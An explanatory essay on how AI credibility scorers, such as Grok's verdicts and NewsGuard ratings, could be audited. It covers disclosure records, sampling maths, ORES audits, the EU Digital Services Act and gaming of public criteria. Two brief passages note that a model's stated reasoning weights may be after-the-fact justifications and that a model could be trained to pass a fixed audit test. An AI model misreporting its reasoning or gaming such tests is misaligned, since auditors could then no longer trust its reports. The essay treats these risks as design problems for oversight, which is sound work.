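Funding is a problem for both middleware and labelers. Daphne Keller, a law scholar at Stanford, raised it in a 2021 reply to Fukuyama in the *Journal of Democracy*, along with doubts about privacy and whether outside companies could process so much content. Many services would also be paying for the same work. At Forethought's higher estimate of ten cents a post, checking a million posts a day would cost one scorer $100,000 a day, and ten scorers $1 million in total. They could save money by sharing one model or one store of evidence, but then they would share its mistakes.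 Fukuyama and colleagues suggested that platforms might share their revenue with middleware companies, which would give the platforms some influence over those companies.

Labelers run by volunteers cost less but may struggle to handle disputes. If one wrongly labels a reporter's account as a source of false news, the reporter's appeal goes to the labeler itself, which may be one person working in their spare time. The harm is smaller than if a dominant scorer made the same mistake, because only the labeler's subscribers see the label. But a reporter might have to contest labels from twenty services instead of one.

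Middleware could also split the public, as in Gooen's story. Fukuyama accepted that some people would choose services that agreed with them, but thought concentrated power was the greater danger. There is little direct evidence either way. Republicans and Democrats on X already tend to ask different bots, yet the two bots' ratings lean the same way politically, so different choices don't always produce different verdicts. But scorers built for partisan customers may differ more.

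A platform could reduce this risk by applying bridging to scorers, displaying a common label only when services with different audiences agree. But Community Notes infers viewpoints from how people have rated notes, and a scorer's audience is a poor substitute for that. If the political lean that Grok and Perplexity share is a bias, their agreement would look like agreement across different viewpoints even though both had made the same mistake. A platform would need to compare the scorers' past verdicts and check some of them against evidence that neither scorer had supplied.

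## What an auditable scorer would have to disclose

A platform that shows a label only when several scorers agree still needs to know how often each of them is wrong, and so does a reader choosing between two scorers. Operators rarely publish that figure, and outsiders can't work it out without records that the operator holds. Forethought therefore wants scorers to leave an audit trail that people can inspect when they disagree about which tool deserves trust. A useful trail would contain six kinds of record:

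| What the scorer publishes | What it could expose |
|---|---|
| Criteria and instructions, with a date for each version | A rule that protects an owner or politician, or standards that loosened while the label stayed the same |
| The evidence behind each verdict | A file that omits the original source, or treats three copies of one post as three sources |
| A log of changed verdicts, with reasons | Quiet corrections, or scores that rise after a threat or a new contract |
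| Error rates by topic, language and political leaning | A good average that hides poor results for one group |
| Funders and customers | People who pay the scorer and gain from its verdicts |
| A route of appeal, with deadlines and published outcomes | Mistakes that only the person rated can spot, and complaints that nobody answers |

Outsiders can learn more from a scorer's records together than separately. Suppose a scorer raises the ratings of 40 pro-government outlets in the month after the government demands the scorer's files. Each change might have a plausible reason, and the criteria might not have changed. Outsiders would need a dated log to notice that the changes all came in the same month and that no opposition outlet's rating rose.

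Appeals need deadlines because most people read a news story soon after it appears. If half of an article's remaining readers arrive each day, a label correction made after one day reaches half of its readers, and one made after a week reaches fewer than 1%.

### How an audit would run

The auditors draw a random sample from the complete list of a scorer's verdicts over a fixed period. They choose the sample themselves because an operator could pick easy items. A panel of people who usually disagree about politics then judges each item without seeing the scorer's verdict or, where possible, the names of the outlet and author. Each panelist works alone from the scorer's written criteria. The auditors compare the panel's verdicts with the scorer's and publish every sampled item, both verdicts, the margin of error and the operator's reply.

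The number of items depends on the precision they want:

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\, p(1-p)}{m^2} = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.1 \times 0.9}{0.03^2} \approx 384$$

Here $p$ is the expected error rate, $m$ is the margin of error, and 1.96 is the standard value for 95% confidence. A sample of about 384 items is therefore enough to estimate a 10% error rate to within three percentage points, whether the scorer has issued a million verdicts or a billion.

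Auditors need another 384 items for each group they want to compare. Even then, the margin of error on the difference between two groups is about four points, so error rates of 10% for left-leaning posts and 14% for right-leaning ones could differ by chance. Reducing that margin to three points takes 768 items per group.

One item can count toward several comparisons. A sample of 1,920 items, spread evenly across five topics, four languages and three political leanings, would include 384 items per topic, 480 per language and 640 per leaning. But it would include only 32 right-leaning posts about health in any one language, too few to estimate the scorer's error rate on them to within ten percentage points.

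Missed falsehoods are harder to measure because false posts are rare. If 5% of posts are false, a random sample of 384 posts includes only about 19 false ones. The auditors would need a much larger sample, or a separate one chosen to contain more falsehoods.

The panel's own mistakes can matter even more than the sample size. The professional fact-checkers in the study of Grok and Perplexity seemed to be right about 72% of the time. If five people that accurate vote and make independent mistakes, the majority is right 86% of the time. A scorer with a true error rate of 10% would then disagree with the panel on 21% of items. If the auditors know the panel's error rate, $q$, they can correct for this:

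$$p = \frac{d - q}{1 - 2q}$$

where $d$ is the share of items on which the scorer and panel disagree. The correction also magnifies the uncertainty, so a three-point margin now takes about 1,350 items rather than 384. An audit that reports a precise error rate without saying how often its judges disagreed is therefore probably claiming too much.

### What NewsGuard shows and what it keeps back

NewsGuard already discloses a lot about individual ratings. It names the writer and editors on each Nutrition Label, gives the site's rating history and includes relevant comments from the publisher. At least one senior editor and both chief executives review every label before publication. NewsGuard posts publishers' complaints online and links to them from the label. It also discloses its investors and bars payments from the publishers it rates.

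A subscriber can check whether a particular verdict fits NewsGuard's criteria, as the Free Beacon did with the verdict on its own site. The system as a whole is much harder to judge, because NewsGuard's description of its process gives no error rate and no deadline for answering complaints, and its FAQ lists customers by type rather than by name. The company also decides for itself whether a complaint is valid.

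Researchers with access to the data have answered some of the wider questions. Complexity Science Hub's *NewsGuard study finds no bias against conservative news outlets* reports that the sites missing from the database don't lean systematically toward either side. Right-leaning American sources scored lower, which Lühring, the researcher, attributes to small partisan sites that lack editorial practices and transparency. This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't show whether analysts apply the criteria equally.

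*Friends as Sensors* (2026), which uses NewsGuard's scores to measure the quality of links on social media, cites research that found the scores stable over time. Stability is useful to a researcher, but it isn't evidence of accuracy, since a scorer that never corrected its mistakes would also produce stable scores.

### Wikipedia's open scorer

ORES, a service from the foundation that runs Wikipedia, went much further. It estimated the quality of articles and the probability that an edit was damaging, and anyone could query it or request its test results. Halfaker and Geiger (2019), in *ORES*, give the results for one English-language model on 19,445 edits, 743 of them damaging. The model caught 412 of those and wrongly flagged 713 good edits. Its published precision was 34%, so about two in three flags were wrong. Volunteers could still use it to decide which edits to review first and choose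 a threshold to suit the job.

ORES also let outsiders change one fact about an edit and request a new score. In one example, the estimated probability that an edit was damaging rose from 6.1% for a registered user to 8.8% for an anonymous one. When the developers ran this test on a whole set of edits, they found that an older model flagged nearly all of them as damaging if the editor was entered as anonymous or new. They replaced it with a model that could still tell good edits from bad. A credibility scorer could offer the same test for outlet names, which strongly influence AI judges.

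Some of the most useful audits came from people with no expertise in machine learning. Volunteers on Italian Wikipedia collected wrongly flagged edits, sorted them by theme and found a cluster around the word "ha", which means "has" in Italian but which the model treated as laughter. On Spanish Wikipedia, a volunteer's program, PatruBOT, undid edits that ORES scored above a certain threshold. Other volunteers checked its decisions, agreed that it made too many mistakes, and had an administrator block it. A later program does the same job with a higher threshold.

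Even so, *ORES-Inspect* (Levonian, Halfaker and Terveen, 2024) argues that ORES was hard to audit. An auditor has to find relevant mistakes, show that they form a pattern and persuade the developers to act. The paper's tool helps with the first two by selecting edits on which ORES and Wikipedia's editors disagreed. This finds mistakes much faster than random sampling, but it misses any that ORES and the editors share, so it can't replace a random sample. The tool also covers only 2019, because ORES's past predictions were available only up to the end of that year.

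*Help migrate WikiLoop*, a page on Wikimedia's public bug tracker, Phabricator, describes the replacement of ORES by a newer service, Lift Wing. The transitional version left out the option to change one fact and rescore an edit, because there was no sign in the logs that anyone relied on it. Logged use is a poor test of whether an auditing tool is needed, since someone might need it only once a year.

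### Audits and data access in the EU

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines that reach 10% of the EU's population each month to assess the risks they create, undergo independent audits, give researchers access to data and explain their algorithms to regulators (Peers 2026, *Digital Services Act*). Fines can reach 6% of worldwide annual turnover. The law covers X, where Grok's verdicts appear, and since August 2026 it has covered ChatGPT as a search engine. Bruns (2026), in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*, finds that classification odd, but the law has no separate category for very large AI platforms. A company that only sells ratings to platforms probably falls outside these rules, even if its scores affect millions of people.

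The audits test whether a company meets its legal duties, not whether its verdicts are right. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes this year's documents as long and legalistic, with nothing on whether companies keep users safe. For example, TikTok reported that it had labeled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in a year, but it was unclear whether that was all the synthetic video on the platform. Without the total, nobody can calculate how many AI-generated videos went unlabeled.

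Auditors sometimes rule against the company they examine. FTI Consulting found Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row and rejected the company's reasons for refusing site-wide age checks. Pornhub still refuses them, so an adverse audit may change little unless a regulator acts on it.

Researcher access could support the audits a scorer needs. Boutopoulou (2026) points out in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* that companies can withdraw voluntary access, which is why a legal right matters. X ended free access to its data for academics in 2023, and Meta closed its research tool CrowdTangle the following year. But Annabell (2026) observes in *Regulating a floating signifier* that the law never defines "data", which lets platforms offer only aggregated, predefined sets. An auditor can't draw a random sample of verdicts from aggregated data. Access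 to X's data is also still incomplete. In July 2026 the Commission gave X six months to carry out its plan for transparency and researcher access (Executive Digest, *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência*, 2026).

### Google researchers' proposal

In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) ask for more than any of these arrangements provides. The paper, published in March by Google DeepMind and Google Research, is about AI systems that pursue knowledge with little supervision and influence what people believe. The researchers want such systems to be competent, honest about the limits of their knowledge, and falsifiable, meaning that others can show when the systems are wrong.

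For each claim, the system should be able to list its evidence and tools, explain how it vetted its sources, and show how it weighted conflicting evidence. It should also state what would overturn its conclusion. In the bus-fare example, the scorer would have to disclose that it gave the transit agency's report a weight of 0.8 and each of the other sources 0.1. It would also have to disclose that "doubled" could still be true if the official count had missed at least 22,000 rides a day, the gap between the 58,000 reported and the 80,000 needed. The driver who posted about broken ticket machines would then know how much evidence to look for.

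Marchal and colleagues also want public logs of major model updates, retractions of false outputs and a way for people to seek redress. The public would help set acceptable error levels in fields such as medicine and law. If two AI systems gave conflicting answers, a third might examine both logs and decide between them. Models often share mistakes, so a human reviewer would be safer for important disputes.

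The paper acknowledges that a model's written reasoning may be a justification produced afterwards and not the real cause of its answer, so the weights in an audit trail could be false. An auditor can test them by removing the agency's report and asking again. If the verdict doesn't change, the report probably didn't have the weight that the scorer claimed. Some people ignore long explanations, and others trust a system more simply because it offers one. The proposal doesn't commit Google's own products to any of these standards.

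### Open rules and gaming

Disclosure also helps people who want a better score than they deserve. Sage Ross of the Wiki Education Foundation built a tool that used ORES to rescore a student's draft with one more heading, image or citation, and then recommended whichever change raised the predicted quality most. This taught students what Wikipedia's editors expect. A content farm could use the same method to find the easiest way to look reliable.

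Publishers respond to published criteria. NewsGuard's *Updates to Ratings*, an undated page, says that nearly a quarter of the sites it has rated changed something to get a higher score. The company's April 2026 criteria mention more than 2,000 sites that improved, or about 6% of the 36,000 it has rated. The figures may come from different years, which is a good reason to date such claims. Nieman Lab, a journalism news site, wrote that an earlier group of these publishers had "tweaked their online presence" to raise their ratings.

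Hiding a scorer's rules prevents less gaming than expected, because anyone who can query it without restriction can repeat Ross's experiment without seeing the criteria. At Forethought's higher estimate of ten cents a check, testing 20 versions of a page costs $2. Determined cheats will do this and most honest publishers probably won't, so secrecy may even give cheats an advantage. Secrecy also makes abuse easier, because outsiders can't read the scorer's instructions and object to them.

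Well-designed criteria can work almost as well when they are public. The easiest way to pass NewsGuard's rule on corrections, for example, is to correct errors. The rule requires actual corrections, at least one a year, whether or not the site has a corrections policy. A site fails if it corrects errors only because NewsGuard is reviewing it, or if it fixes trivial mistakes but repeatedly leaves serious falsehoods in place.

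An operator could publish its rules, investigate randomly chosen outlets in depth, and keep secret only which outlets it will investigate. If it investigates one outlet in ten each year, an outlet that games its score for five years has a 41% chance of being investigated at least once. Most such outlets would still escape investigation, so random investigations can't make up for criteria that are easy to fake.

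The scorer could also publish its exact test questions or instructions after six months, once it had replaced them. To make later tampering detectable, it could immediately publish a cryptographic hash of them, a short code that no longer matches if anyone alters the text. But the delay would also hide abuse. Voters wouldn't learn about a biased instruction added in September until long after a November election.

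Confidential access would let auditors see everything at once without showing it to cheats. But the public would have to trust the auditors' conclusions and couldn't find problems for itself, as users did with Grok's instructions. It is probably best to publish the criteria and instructions from the start, release old test questions after a delay, and reserve confidential access for the filters that detect planted evidence. Publishing those filters would help attackers immediately, and readers don't need them to understand a verdict.

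### What an audit can miss

A scorer with a low error rate can still fail everywhere at once. On February 23, 2026, a fault in Lift Wing stopped Wikipedia's editors from using its scores to filter recent edits, according to Wikimedia Phabricator. Public code and years of volunteer audits didn't prevent the outage. A wrong verdict shown to every reader can do similar damage, and readers can't tell from an overall error rate of 2% which story will be misjudged.

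An audit also measures the scorer only as it was when the auditors drew their sample. If the operator replaces the model a month later, the old error rate may no longer apply. Repeating a small fixed test after every update would catch large changes, but auditors would need to keep some of the items private because the operator might train the new model to do well on the test.

Public code explains the rules around a model better than the model itself. Wack and Warren could learn from X's code that Community Notes never displays notes confirming that a post is accurate. No line of code explains why Grok rates one source as more credible than another, so auditors have to rely on experiments, such as changing an outlet's name or removing a piece of evidence.

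Companies can also influence the auditors who check them. The Digital Services Act makes platforms pay for their own audits, so a strict auditor may lose a client. Even when auditors are honest, an operator can mislead the public by choosing which results to publish. Suppose an operator whose scorer has a 10% error rate commissions five separate audits of 384 items each and publishes only the most favorable one. The published error rate would average about 8.2% by chance alone. Operators should therefore have to register each audit before it begins and publish the result whatever it is. A regulator could also assign auditors by lot and pay them from a common fund, although a government that wanted to control the scorer could then try to control the regulator.
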